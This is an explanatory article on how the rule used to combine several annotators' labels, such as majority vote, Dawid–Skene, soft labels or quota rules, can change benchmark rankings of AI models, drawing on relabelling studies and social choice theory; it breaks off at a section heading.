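# How the choice of label aggregation rule can reorder model rankings on benchmarks

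## From several people's labels to a ranking of models

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers compare AI models. Some benchmarks use questions with one correct answer, such as arithmetic problems. Others rely on people to judge, for example, whether a comment is offensive, what a photograph shows, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Because people disagree about such things, benchmark makers often ask several people about each case, combine their answers into one reference answer, and rank the models by how often they match the reference answers. The procedure for combining people's answers is called the aggregation rule. Several rules are in use, and they can produce different reference answers from the same human answers. If enough reference answers change, two models can trade places in the ranking, even though the models and the test cases are the same.

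### One comment, five annotators

Three of five people might call a comment under a news story offensive. The comment is an item (one thing to be labelled), the five people are annotators, and the record of which annotator chose which label is the set of per-annotator labels. Splits like this are common. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) had five crowd workers judge each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter. Exactly three of the five called the tweet offensive in 1,389 cases (13%), and exactly two did in another 1,673 (16%). The researchers had picked the tweets to include many hard ones. For the unselected pool of 400,000 tweets, they put the share of three-to-two splits at about 12%.

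The comment's reference label, against which models are scored, depends on the rule. Majority vote picks the label most annotators chose, so the comment counts as offensive. Dawid–Skene, a statistical model that estimates each annotator's error rates and each item's true label together, may give either label, depending on how reliable the three who called it offensive look across everything else they labelled. A soft label records the comment as 60% offensive and 40% not. A rule of "offensive if anyone says so" marks it offensive, and would do so even with a single vote.

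Majority vote and the "anyone" rule agree on this comment. They disagree on comments with only one or two votes for "offensive", which are common. By Leonardelli and colleagues' counts, majority vote labels 31% of their tweets offensive, while the "anyone" rule would label 66% offensive on the same votes.

A hard label is a reference that gives a single label. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) notes that in a two-label task it is usually a 0 or a 1, and that majority voting is the most common way to get one. A soft label gives each option a share instead. Dawid–Skene outputs a probability for each label, so a benchmark maker can keep the probabilities as a soft label or take the most likely label as a hard one.

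With hard labels, a model gets a point for each comment where its answer, such as "offensive", matches the reference label, and accuracy is the share of points won. Soft labels need a different metric, one that compares the model's probabilities with the split among the annotators. A benchmark maker who moves from majority vote to soft labels therefore generally changes both the labels and the metric, so if the ranking changes, the result does not show which of the two caused it.

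A third reason rankings can change is chance in who did the labelling. Leonardelli and colleagues had new workers relabel 1,173 tweets from the test set of OffensEval 2020, a competition in detecting offensive language. Five people judged each tweet, and 75 tweets (6.4%) received a label different from the official one. Half of those 75 were three-to-two splits. The competing systems also did worse on tweets that divided the workers. Across 81 submissions, the average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 where one worker dissented, and 0.656 on three-to-two splits. Part of that drop may reflect the labels more than the systems, since a label that one changed vote would overturn is an unreliable standard to score against.

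Five annotators choosing between two labels always produce a majority, but with three labels their votes can split two, two and one, so majority voting needs a tie-breaking rule. *Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (2024) describes about 8,300 tweets in Amharic, an Ethiopian language, each labelled by five annotators. All five agreed on only 39% of the tweets. Two-two ties were broken in favour of "hate" first and "offensive" next. This is defensible for a moderation tool, but it tilts the reference labels towards the harsher reading, which readers could easily miss if the dataset is described only as "majority-voted".

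### Why annotators disagree

Annotators sometimes give different labels because one of them made a mistake, such as misreading a word, clicking the wrong option, or rushing through the work for the pay. Plank (2022), in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, separates these errors from differences between plausible labels, and proposes the term "human label variation" for the latter. The item may be ambiguous, the annotator may be unsure, two people may really disagree, or more than one answer may be right. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold.

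If annotators disagree only because of slips, each item has a true label, and the aggregation rule should recover it. Majority vote does this well when the slips are independent. If five annotators each get one item in ten wrong, their majority label is wrong on fewer than one item in a hundred. If some annotators slip far more than others, a rule that gives them less weight, such as Dawid–Skene, should do better still.

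Slips do not seem to explain most of the three-to-two tweets, though. Leonardelli and colleagues planted a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five and threw out all the work of anyone who scored below 70% on these checks. Among the splits that remained, they found many tweets that referred to earlier messages the annotators could not see. Others vented anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions. To test whether the majority label on such tweets was better than a random one, the team trained a classifier on 900 of them. It reached an F1 of 0.639 with the real labels and 0.505 with random labels. The bare majority therefore carries some information, but it leaves out much of what the five people thought.

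Annotators may also disagree because they understand the instructions differently, a problem that changing the aggregation rule mostly cannot fix. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends rewriting the guidelines or merging categories that annotators keep confusing. The purpose of the guidelines matters too. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) uses an existing distinction between prescriptive guidelines, which give every annotator the same reading to apply, and descriptive ones, which ask annotators for their own judgement. Under prescriptive guidelines, a split means that somebody misapplied the standard or that the standard has a gap, and a single reference label is a sensible goal. Under descriptive guidelines, researchers want to collect the spread of opinion, which a single label discards.

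Some disagreement also comes from lasting differences of view. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well each annotator agreed with the majority label, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. In a sentiment dataset, around a third of the 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. White annotators in that dataset averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37, a statistically significant difference, while the gaps by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap is small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26), so these results are better evidence that majority vote leaves out the views of many individuals than that it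 leaves out those of one whole group. Some of those individuals will have been careless, as the researchers acknowledge.

The choice of rule therefore depends on why annotators disagree. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) explains this using voting theory. If a true label exists, annotators report it with some error, and the best rule depends on the kind of error. If the matter is subjective, annotators are closer to voters with legitimate interests, and a soft label that preserves their disagreement is a more natural target. A benchmark maker might also decide to give some people's judgement more weight, for instance that of the group a comment attacks.

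Votes are recorded without reasons, so a three-to-two split looks the same whether the two people in the minority misclicked or saw an insult differently. Plank lists distinguishing errors from real variation as one of the field's open problems. Most datasets probably contain both, so any single rule will be wrong for some of their items.

### How datasets combine labels in practice

Majority vote is the most common way to combine several labels per item into one, at least among dataset makers who disclose their method. Klie and colleagues found this in a review of 591 papers that introduced text datasets.

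| Method | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34% |
| Manual curation, usually by an expert | 14% |
| Probabilistic aggregation (Dawid–Skene) | 1% |
| Other | 2% |
| Unclear or not reported | 46% |

The 1% is two papers. A third tried a probabilistic method but went back to majority vote because it gave better results. The sample leans towards popular datasets from leading conferences, so practice elsewhere is probably less careful.

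Hate speech research shows more variety. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 48 used a simple majority, 27 used extra annotators to settle disputes, eight used meetings, and nine left out the items people disagreed on. A few set their own threshold for the number of "hateful" votes needed, or broke ties towards "hateful". Discarding disputed items is also a choice of rule, and it makes the test easier by removing the cases on which other rules would differ.

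Reporting has improved since 2018 but is still incomplete. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025 at the main conferences in natural language processing (NLP). Papers named the source of their annotators for 90% of tasks but often left out how they resolved disagreements. Studies that used people to evaluate models reported less than studies that built datasets, which is unfortunate because rankings usually rest on the evaluation studies. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) finds that evaluation against single reference labels is still the norm, and recommends reporting each model's performance under majority vote, soft labels and per-annotator labels side by side.

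Few dataset makers publish what others would need to do that. Prabhakaran and colleagues distinguish four levels of release, and each level limits which rules an outsider can try:

- With only the combined label, the commonest case, an outsider cannot rerun any rule.
- With the share of votes for each label, it is possible to recompute majority vote, soft labels and rules with a different threshold.
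- With anonymous per-annotator labels, Dawid–Skene becomes possible too, because it has to follow the same annotator from item to item.
- With demographic information as well, a researcher can give more weight to a particular group.

Dataset makers often withhold individual votes, partly for convenience, since standard training and scoring methods expect one label per item. Some also believe that each item has a single correct label and that the votes are only a means of finding it. Privacy is another reason, particularly on sensitive subjects. Leonardelli and colleagues argue for keeping disagreement visible and share their annotations on request, but they removed the workers' identifiers so that nobody could infer an individual's biases. Some datasets have few votes to release because their makers, to save money, collected several labels only for a subset, enough to calculate an agreement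 figure, and one label for everything else. Tests of how the aggregation rule affects a ranking therefore have to use the minority of datasets whose makers kept and shared the votes.

### Measuring how far a ranking has moved

Once a researcher has scored the same models under two rules, there are two rankings to compare. The usual measure is Kendall's tau, which works by looking at every pair of models. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same model ahead, and discordant if they do not. For n models with C concordant and D discordant pairs, and no ties,

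τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the number of pairs. Tau is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs. If only two neighbouring models swap places, 14 pairs are concordant and one is discordant, so tau is 13/15, or 0.867.

That figure is the same wherever in the list the swap happens. The table below starts from six models in the order A B C D E F and shows what tau does and does not measure.

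| Order under the new rule | Discordant pairs | Tau | Models displaced | New first place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B C D F E | 1 | 0.867 | 2 | No |
| B A C D E F | 1 | 0.867 | 2 | Yes |
| A B C E F D | 2 | 0.733 | 3 | No |
| B A D C E F | 2 | 0.733 | 4 | Yes |
| B C D E F A | 5 | 0.333 | 6 | Yes |

The first two rows have the same tau, but only the change in the second would affect which model a buyer picks or which laboratory can announce a record. Reports should therefore list the number of models that changed rank, and whether first place changed, next to tau. This matters more for longer lists. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so swapping the top two leaves tau at 0.989, which most readers would take to mean that the ranking had not changed.

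Tau also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If a stricter rule lowered every model's score by ten points, tau would still be exactly 1. But if one relabelled comment made two models a hundredth of a point apart swap places, tau would fall. Klie and colleagues advise against using tau to measure agreement between annotators for a related reason, which is that two people can put items in the same order while one consistently gives much higher marks. Tau is a reasonable choice for comparing model rankings because order matters there, but it is best reported with the score gap between any two models that swapped.

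## How changed labels change a ranking

A new aggregation rule can change many labels without changing the difference between two models' scores. On a two-label benchmark scored by accuracy, simple counting shows which changes affect that difference.

### Deciding items

Suppose models A and B each label the same comments as offensive or not offensive. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, whatever the reference label is. Where they disagree, exactly one matches the reference label. These comments are the deciding items, and A's lead over B is the number of them A gets right minus the number B gets right.

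If a new rule flips the label of an item on which the models agree, both gain a point or both lose one, and the lead stays the same. If it flips a deciding item that only A had right, A loses a point and B gains one, so the lead falls by two. Let a be the number of flipped items on which only A had been right, and b the number on which only B had been right. Then

new lead = old lead + 2(b − a)

B overtakes A when a − b is more than half of A's old lead.

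On a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items, model A gets 820 right and model B gets 812. A new aggregation rule then flips 60 labels. The models gave the same answer on 40 of these items, and both had been right on 20 and wrong on 20, so these flips change neither total. The models disagreed on the other 20 items, where A had been right 13 times and B seven times. A loses 13 points and gains seven, which brings it to 814. B loses seven and gains 13, which brings it to 818 and puts it ahead of A.

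The outcome depends on how those 20 deciding items divide:

| Only A had been right | Only B had been right | A's new score | B's new score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 820 | 812 | A by 8 |
| 12 | 8 | 816 | 816 | Tie |
| 13 | 7 | 814 | 818 | B by 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 800 | 832 | B by 32 |

The share of labels that changed is therefore a poor predictor of whether the ranking will change. Five flips on items where the models disagree could reverse this ranking if A had been right on all five, while hundreds of flips on items where the models agree would not.

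On benchmarks with three or more labels, the new reference label may match neither model's prediction, and the lead then changes by one instead of two. When the metric is F1, the gap can change even if the flipped label is on an item where the models agree, because F1 also depends on how often each model predicts the label being scored.

### When the flips favour one model

Two models are more likely to swap places when the gap between their scores is small, when the new rule flips many deciding items, and when most of those flips go against the leader. Small gaps are common at the top of mature benchmarks. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers identifying what a word means in a given sentence, warns that when the leading systems are within a point of each other, errors in a few percent of the reference labels can decide their order.

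Label flips that hurt both models equally cancel out. If every label has the same chance η of flipping, the leader loses slightly more items on average because it has won more of the deciding items, so its expected lead shrinks to (1 − 2η) times its old size. With a 6% flip rate, a lead of eight items becomes about seven. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) proves a general version for c possible labels. If every item has the same chance of a wrong label, and every wrong label is equally likely, the expected order of any two classifiers stays the same as long as that chance is below (c − 1)/c. No other kind of label noise preserves the order for every pair of classifiers and every dataset.

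Label errors can change a ranking when they match a model's own errors. *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) gives an example in which 6% of the reference labels are wrong. A spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5% could then appear to have any rate from 5.5% to 6.5%, depending on how many of the labellers' mistakes it repeats. A filter with a true rate of 1% could appear anywhere from 5% to 7%, so the worse filter could rank higher. *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) had already derived upper and lower bounds on a classifier's true error rate when its mistakes and the labeller's are related.

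In practice, Cormack and Kołcz found that changing the labels made little difference to the ranking. They ranked 17 email filters on 80,476 emails under three sets of labels, comparing each pair of filters only on the emails where the two disagreed (the deciding items). Any two sets of labels disagreed on 7% to 10% of the emails, but only two to four of the 136 pairs of filters swapped places from one set to another. None of the swaps was statistically significant, and the same filter came first under all three sets.

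A new aggregation rule affects models less evenly than random noise does, because it mostly changes the labels of items that divided the annotators. If A leads B because it is better at guessing the majority's choice on those items, a rule that overturns close votes will lower A's score more than B's.

Some rule changes also flip labels in only one direction. Moving from majority vote to "offensive if any annotator says so" can only change labels from "not offensive" to "offensive". On each flipped item where two models disagree, the model that answered "offensive" becomes the correct one, so the model that uses that label more often gains. On the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, this change would flip about 35% of the labels, which could overturn a large lead.

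Training can also make label flips favor some models over others. A model trained on majority labels learns the majority's habits, including its mistakes, and will tend to lose points under a rule that departs from them. The closest evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, although researchers there corrected the labels rather than changing the aggregation rule. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images in the validation set, which most researchers use as the test set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

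Four of the 45 pairs among the ten models in their results changed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.82. In all four, a model trained to match images with text overtook one that the researchers class as supervised, meaning it relied on labelled images. EfficientNetV2, a supervised model, led SigLIP2-g by 87.07% to 86.74% on the old labels but trailed it by 88.23% to 88.99% on the new ones. The two were less than half a point apart on images with a single label that the relabelling confirmed, but SigLIP2-g led by almost six points on images where the relabelling overturned the old label. The scoring also changed, because a third of the images now had several acceptable answers, so the new labels may not account for the whole shift.

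Even very uneven score changes can leave two models in the same order if the gap between them is large enough. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that PaliGemma 2 gained 10.8 points in an earlier relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes, more than any of the other 12 models. It still came last because it had started 25 points behind the next-lowest model.

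### How likely a swap is

Before trying a new rule, a benchmark maker usually does not know which labels it will flip, but can treat the shift in A's lead as random. If the shift is roughly normal, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, and A leads by g, then

chance that B overtakes A ≈ Φ(−g/s)

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The chance is about 31% when the gap is half of s, 16% when it equals s, and 2% when it is twice s.

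If k deciding items flip independently, and each is equally likely to have been A's or B's, then s is 2√k items. In the example above, k is 20, s is about 8.9 and the gap is eight, so the chance of a swap is about 19%. (Exact counting gives a 13% chance that B takes the lead and a 12% chance of a tie, and the approximation counts about half of the tie probability as a swap.) With four times as many deciding flips, s only doubles, and the chance rises to 33%.

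Flips matter more when they tend to favor B. If they reduce A's lead by m items on average, the chance that B overtakes A becomes Φ(−(g − m)/s). Suppose each of the 20 flips has a 65% chance of hitting an item that A had right. Then m is 12, s is about 8.5, and the chance that B overtakes A rises from 19% to 68%. A benchmark maker who assumes balanced flips can therefore badly underestimate the risk.

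Researchers have used this kind of calculation to compare search engines without knowing which unread documents people would judge relevant. *Minimal Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation* (Carterette, Allan and Sitaraman, 2006) showed that the difference between two engines' scores is close to normally distributed across all possible judgements. In one simulation, the estimated chance that two engines were in the reverse order was 48% for a pair whose true scores differed by 0.007, but only 14% for a pair that differed by 0.003. The size of the gap is therefore not enough to tell how reliable a ranking is, because the uncertainty varies from pair to pair.

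The chance that at least one pair swaps also grows with the number of models. A ranking of 10 models has nine pairs of neighbours. If each had an independent 5% chance of swapping, the chance of at least one swap would be 37%, and with 50 models it would be 92%. These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring pairs share models and so are not independent. But adding a model can never make it less likely that some pair swaps. New models also tend to land between existing ones, which narrows the gaps. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) resampled the tasks of a benchmark with a public leaderboard to see which models the benchmark could reliably tell apart, and put 13 models in the top tier. It would be surprising if a new rule left every pair in order on a leaderboard that crowded.

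### When people rate each model's own output

So far, all the models have shared one set of reference labels. Other benchmarks ask people to judge what each model produces, for example by passing or failing each picture it draws. If a new way of combining those judgements turns a fail into a pass, one model gains a point and no other model's score moves. (On preference leaderboards, where people pick the better of two models' answers, a changed vote affects both models in that comparison.)

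With separate ratings, a changed verdict moves the gap between two models by one point, while with shared labels a flipped deciding item moves it by two. But every changed verdict affects the gap, whereas flipping a shared label has no effect if the models agree on that item. Suppose A passes on 820 of 1,000 outputs and B on 812, and a new rule changes 60 verdicts for each model, with changes in either direction equally likely. Then s is √120, or about 11, and the chance of a swap is 23%, slightly higher than with the shared labels.

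A stricter aggregation rule can change the ranking if raters disagree more about one model's outputs than another's, because the rule lowers that model's score more.

On a benchmark for models that generate images, *KnowVis* (2026) checked the judge's verdicts on five models, corrected the errors it found and ranked the models again. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.80, which for five models means that two adjacent models swapped places and the other nine pairs kept their order.

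### Studies that corrected the labels

The best-known study of wrong labels in test sets, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), examined ten widely used datasets. An algorithm used a trained model's predictions to flag items whose labels were likely wrong. Five crowd workers then checked each flagged item, or each item in a sample of them for the two largest datasets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers confirmed it.

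| Dataset | Contents | Estimated share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photos, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | Newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | Photos, 256 classes | 1.54% |
| IMDB | Film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | Photos, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photos, 100 classes | 5.85% |
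| QuickDraw | Doodles | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the workers saw only flagged items. When experts reviewed a sample that included unflagged ImageNet images, their results implied an error rate closer to 20%.

The ranking of 34 models on ImageNet stayed largely the same after the researchers corrected 1,428 labels and dropped about 1,500 images on which the workers had not settled on a single answer. On the 1,428 relabelled images alone, however, the ranking changed drastically. NASNet-large fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. ResNet-18 matched 6.5% of the original labels on these images and 82.4% of the corrected ones, while NASNet-large matched 19.6% and 66.3%.

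Northcutt and colleagues suggest as one explanation that larger models learn more of a dataset's systematic mistakes. Their correction method may also have contributed. Each corrected label was the top prediction of the ResNet-50 that had flagged the image, which could favour models that resemble it.

In a simulation, the study's researchers removed correctly labelled images from the test set at random and scored the models on corrected labels. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes the larger ResNet-50 when the share of originally mislabelled images rises from 2.9% to about 9%. The 9% is hard to reconcile with their other figures. ResNet-18 led by 8.7 points on the relabelled images, so overtaking at 9% would require ResNet-50 to lead by less than one point on the rest. The accuracies usually published for the two models are about six points apart, which would put the point of overtaking at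 around 40%. A similar result for CIFAR-10, in which the small VGG-11 overtakes VGG-19, rests on just 18 relabelled images.

The number of corrections also depended on an aggregation rule. Northcutt and colleagues used a quota rule, which assigns a label once a fixed number of workers have chosen it. With a quota of three workers out of five, they corrected 1,428 ImageNet labels. Requiring all five to agree would have reduced that to 468 corrections. The ranking of models on the relabelled images changed drastically under both quotas.

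Volkov and colleagues did find reversals on the full ImageNet set, probably because they corrected many more labels and compared models trained in different ways. All 34 models in the 2021 study were trained on ImageNet's original training labels.

Correcting very noisy labels does not always change a ranking much. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) studied ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark built from images that an earlier model had failed to classify. Of the images that came from ImageNet, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 classifiers, accepting only the classes that annotators had found in each image. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.93, which means that roughly 180 of the 5,253 pairs of models swapped order, but models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

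Guo's results also show how much the scoring method matters. Accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels raised it from 64.3% to 65.3% on the images that contained a valid class.

The largest change in ranking comes from BIRD, a benchmark on which AI systems turn questions into database queries. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 of its questions, found faults in 48 and corrected them. When they retested 16 systems, ranks changed by five places on average and by as many as nine. CHESS rose from seventh place to joint first as its score went from 62% to 81%, while the previous leader fell to seventh.

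The ranking could reverse because the gaps between systems were small, many results changed, and the changes helped some systems far more than others. But the new reference answers were only part of the reason results changed. Jin and colleagues also reworded 19 questions, changed the background information supplied with 17 and edited the database for six, so the test itself was partly different. The clearest evidence that the reference answers mattered is that CHESS went from wrong to right on 12 questions where only the reference query had changed.

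## What social choice theory proves about voting on labels

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes into joint decisions. It applies well to labelling, where each item is an election, the annotators are the voters, and the possible labels are the candidates. Theorists write down conditions that a sensible voting rule should meet, then work out which rules meet all of them.

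### May's theorem

For a choice between two labels, majority vote is the only rule that meets four conditions, as Kenneth May proved in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* lists them:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible set of votes.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same if annotators trade votes with each other.
- Neutrality: if every annotator switches to the other label, the result switches too.
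- Positive responsiveness: if a label is winning or tied and another annotator switches to it, that label wins.

The proof for five annotators starts with anonymity, which means that only the vote count matters. Suppose a three-to-two vote for "offensive" did not produce "offensive". By neutrality, a three-to-two vote for "not offensive" would not produce "not offensive" either, so "offensive" would win or tie with only two votes. If one more annotator switched to "offensive", positive responsiveness would make it win with three votes, which contradicts the assumption. Positive responsiveness also implies that "offensive" wins with four or five votes.

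Any other rule that picks between two labels must break at least one condition, and knowing which one can help identify the models that might gain from it.

| Rule | Condition it breaks | Models that could gain |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" if anyone says so | Neutrality | Those that answer "offensive" more often |
| Ties go to "offensive" | Neutrality | Those that answer "offensive" more often |
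| One expert's vote counts double | Anonymity | Those that agree with the expert |
| Drop the item unless four of five agree | Positive responsiveness | Those that do worse on divided items |

May's theorem doesn't cover soft labels, because they record how the annotators' votes were split instead of selecting one label. It also doesn't cover rules such as Dawid–Skene, which weight annotators by their votes on other items, because the theorem applies to one decision at a time.

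Breaking a condition can be reasonable. Criminal courts deliberately break neutrality by presuming innocence, and a moderation team might prefer to presume harm.

### Quota rules

A quota rule assigns a label such as "offensive" when at least q of n voters choose it. One vote is enough when q = 1, all voters must agree when q = n, and majority vote lies in between. Belardinelli and Grandi (2018) study these rules in *Database Aggregation* as a way to merge databases, where each source accepts or rejects each entry, but the same mathematics applies to two labels. They prove that quota rules are exactly the rules that satisfy anonymity, independence (the result for an entry depends only on the votes about that entry) and monotonicity (extra support never turns acceptance into rejection). With an odd number of voters, majority vote is the only quota rule that also treats all entries alike and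 treats acceptance and rejection symmetrically.

A comment with two "offensive" votes out of five is offensive under a quota of one or two and not offensive under a quota of three, four or five. In Leonardelli and colleagues' tweet dataset, a quota of one (the "anyone" rule) would label 66% of tweets offensive, a quota of two about 47%, a quota of three (majority vote) 31%, and a quota of four about 18%. Some researchers favour low quotas so that a minority's objections count, but a particular quota follows from the mathematics only if the benchmark maker wants the two labels treated equally.

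### When a true label exists

May's conditions concern fairness between voters and between options, and they don't assume that any option is correct. The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem assumes that each item has a true label. Each annotator picks that label with the same probability p, which is above one half whichever label is true, and annotators' errors are independent given the true label. Under these assumptions, a majority is right more often than any single annotator, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

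With three annotators who are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. The majority's accuracy rises to 83.7% with five such annotators and 92.2% with eleven. If each annotator is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding more annotators lowers accuracy further.

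These gains carry over to model comparisons. If label errors are random and occur at rate η, one model's measured lead over another would be 1 − 2η times its true lead. Labels from one annotator who is right 70% of the time (η = 0.3) would preserve 40% of the lead, and majority labels from three such annotators (η = 0.216) would preserve 57%.

The assumptions are strong, because p has to exceed one half on every kind of item. Suppose annotators are right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the comments but only 10% of the time on the rest, perhaps sarcastic ones that most people misread. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall. But a majority of three is right only 75.7% of the time, and adding annotators can't raise that above 80%, because a larger group's majority is even more likely to misread the sarcastic comments. A model that misreads sarcasm in the same way would be marked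 correct on those comments.

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that there is a basic tension between the independence and competence assumptions. In the sarcasm example, for instance, the annotators' errors are independent only when the sarcastic comments are considered separately from the others, but then competence fails on the sarcastic ones.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

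If annotators differ in accuracy, giving everyone one vote wastes information. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, found the best weights for a choice between two options. An annotator who is right with probability p should get a weight of

w = log(p / (1 − p))

This follows from Bayes' rule. A vote from that annotator multiplies the odds in favour of the chosen label by p/(1 − p), and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. The result assumes that errors are independent, that both labels are equally likely beforehand, and that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

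If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two are right 60% of the time, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, using natural logarithms. The first annotator therefore always decides, and the labels are 90% accurate. Majority vote among the three would be right only 79.2% of the time. Six of the 60% annotators would all have to agree to outvote the 90% one. An annotator at 50% gets no weight, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so their vote for one label counts as evidence for the other.

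When one label is rare, the sum needs an extra term for the prior odds. If only 10% of comments are offensive and three annotators, each right 70% of the time, split two to one for "offensive", the chance that the comment is offensive is only about 21%, so the minority's label, "not offensive", is more likely to be correct.

The formula counts each vote as separate evidence, so it fails when annotators' errors are correlated. Suppose two 80% annotators always copy each other. Together they get a weight of 2.77, which is enough to outvote the 90% annotator whenever they disagree, so the labels are right 80% of the time instead of 90%.

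The formula also requires a true label, because p is undefined without one. When there is no true label, estimates of accuracy usually measure agreement with other annotators, so an annotator loses weight for a considered minority view just as for carelessness. The next section covers how Dawid–Skene and related models learn weights from the votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a separate defence of majority vote for such cases, which is that it leaves the fewest voters on the losing side. But if some people have more at stake than others, the rule that maximises total satisfaction weights each vote by that person's stake.

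### A framework for collective annotation

Endriss and Fernández applied these ideas to language datasets in *Collective Annotation of Linguistic Resources* (2013). They treat each annotator's answers as a single list, including "don't know" answers and items the annotator never saw, and an aggregation rule combines all the lists into one. This lets them ask whether votes on one item should affect the label of another.

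Endriss and Fernández adapt three conditions from voting theory. Anonymity means the same as in May's theorem, and they consider it natural when nothing is known about the annotators. Their neutrality condition applies to items instead of labels. If the same people gave the same answers on two items, both should get the same label. A benchmark maker who knows something about particular items might reasonably violate this condition. Independence requires an item's label to depend only on the votes for that item. They reject independence because someone who calls nearly everything offensive provides little evidence by calling one more comment offensive.

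Some tasks also need the combined labels to be consistent with each other. If words X and Y are synonyms, and Y and Z are synonyms, then X and Z should not be antonyms. Majority vote can break this requirement even when every annotator respects it:

| | X and Y | Y and Z | X and Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Synonyms | Synonyms | Synonyms |
| Annotator 2 | Synonyms | Antonyms | Antonyms |
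| Annotator 3 | Antonyms | Synonyms | Antonyms |
| Majority | Synonyms | Synonyms | Antonyms |

Endriss and Fernández propose bias-correcting majority rules, which use votes on other items to give less weight to labels that an annotator chooses often. The table shows the weights for an annotator who chooses "offensive" 20% of the time, while annotators as a whole choose it 50% of the time.

| Rule | Weight of a vote | "Offensive" | "Not offensive" |
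|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | Annotator's share of the other label | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 1 + overall share − annotator's share | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Relative | Overall share ÷ annotator's share | 2.5 | 0.625 |

These rules still satisfy anonymity, since anyone with the same voting record would get the same weights.

They also propose greedy consensus rules. Each rule finds the item with the strongest majority, fixes its label, and removes every annotator who has now disagreed with more than t of the fixed labels. It then repeats with the remaining annotators until every item has a label. If t equals the number of items, no annotator is removed and the result is majority vote.

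Endriss and Fernández tested the rules on 800 pairs of texts. Ten crowd workers had labelled each pair according to whether the second text follows from the first, and expert labels were available for comparison. The last column below is calculated from the paper's agreement figures.

| Rule | Agreement with experts | Labels that differ from majority vote with ties to "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, ties to "no" | 91.9% | – |
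| Majority, ties to "yes" | 87.5% | 8.1% |
| Complement | 91.1% | 4.0% |
| Difference | 91.5% | 2.4% |
| Relative | 90.8% | 3.1% |
| Greedy consensus, t = 0 | 86.6% | 11.0% |
| Greedy consensus, t = 15 | 92.5% | 3.9% |

Sixty-five pairs had five votes on each side, so the tie-breaking rule alone changed more labels than any of the bias corrections did. Breaking ties at random gives 89.7% agreement on average, with a possible range of 85.6% to 93.8% depending on how the ties are broken. A second expert annotation matched the first on only 95% of the pairs, so a one-point difference between rules is small compared with the experts' own disagreements.

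The strict version of greedy consensus kept only 46 of the 164 workers and did poorly. The lenient version removed eight and did best, which suggests that excluding a few extreme outliers is more useful than requiring agreement. But 124 of the workers had labelled only 20 pairs each, so most of them would have found it very hard to exceed a limit of 15 disagreements.

### The 2014 follow-ups

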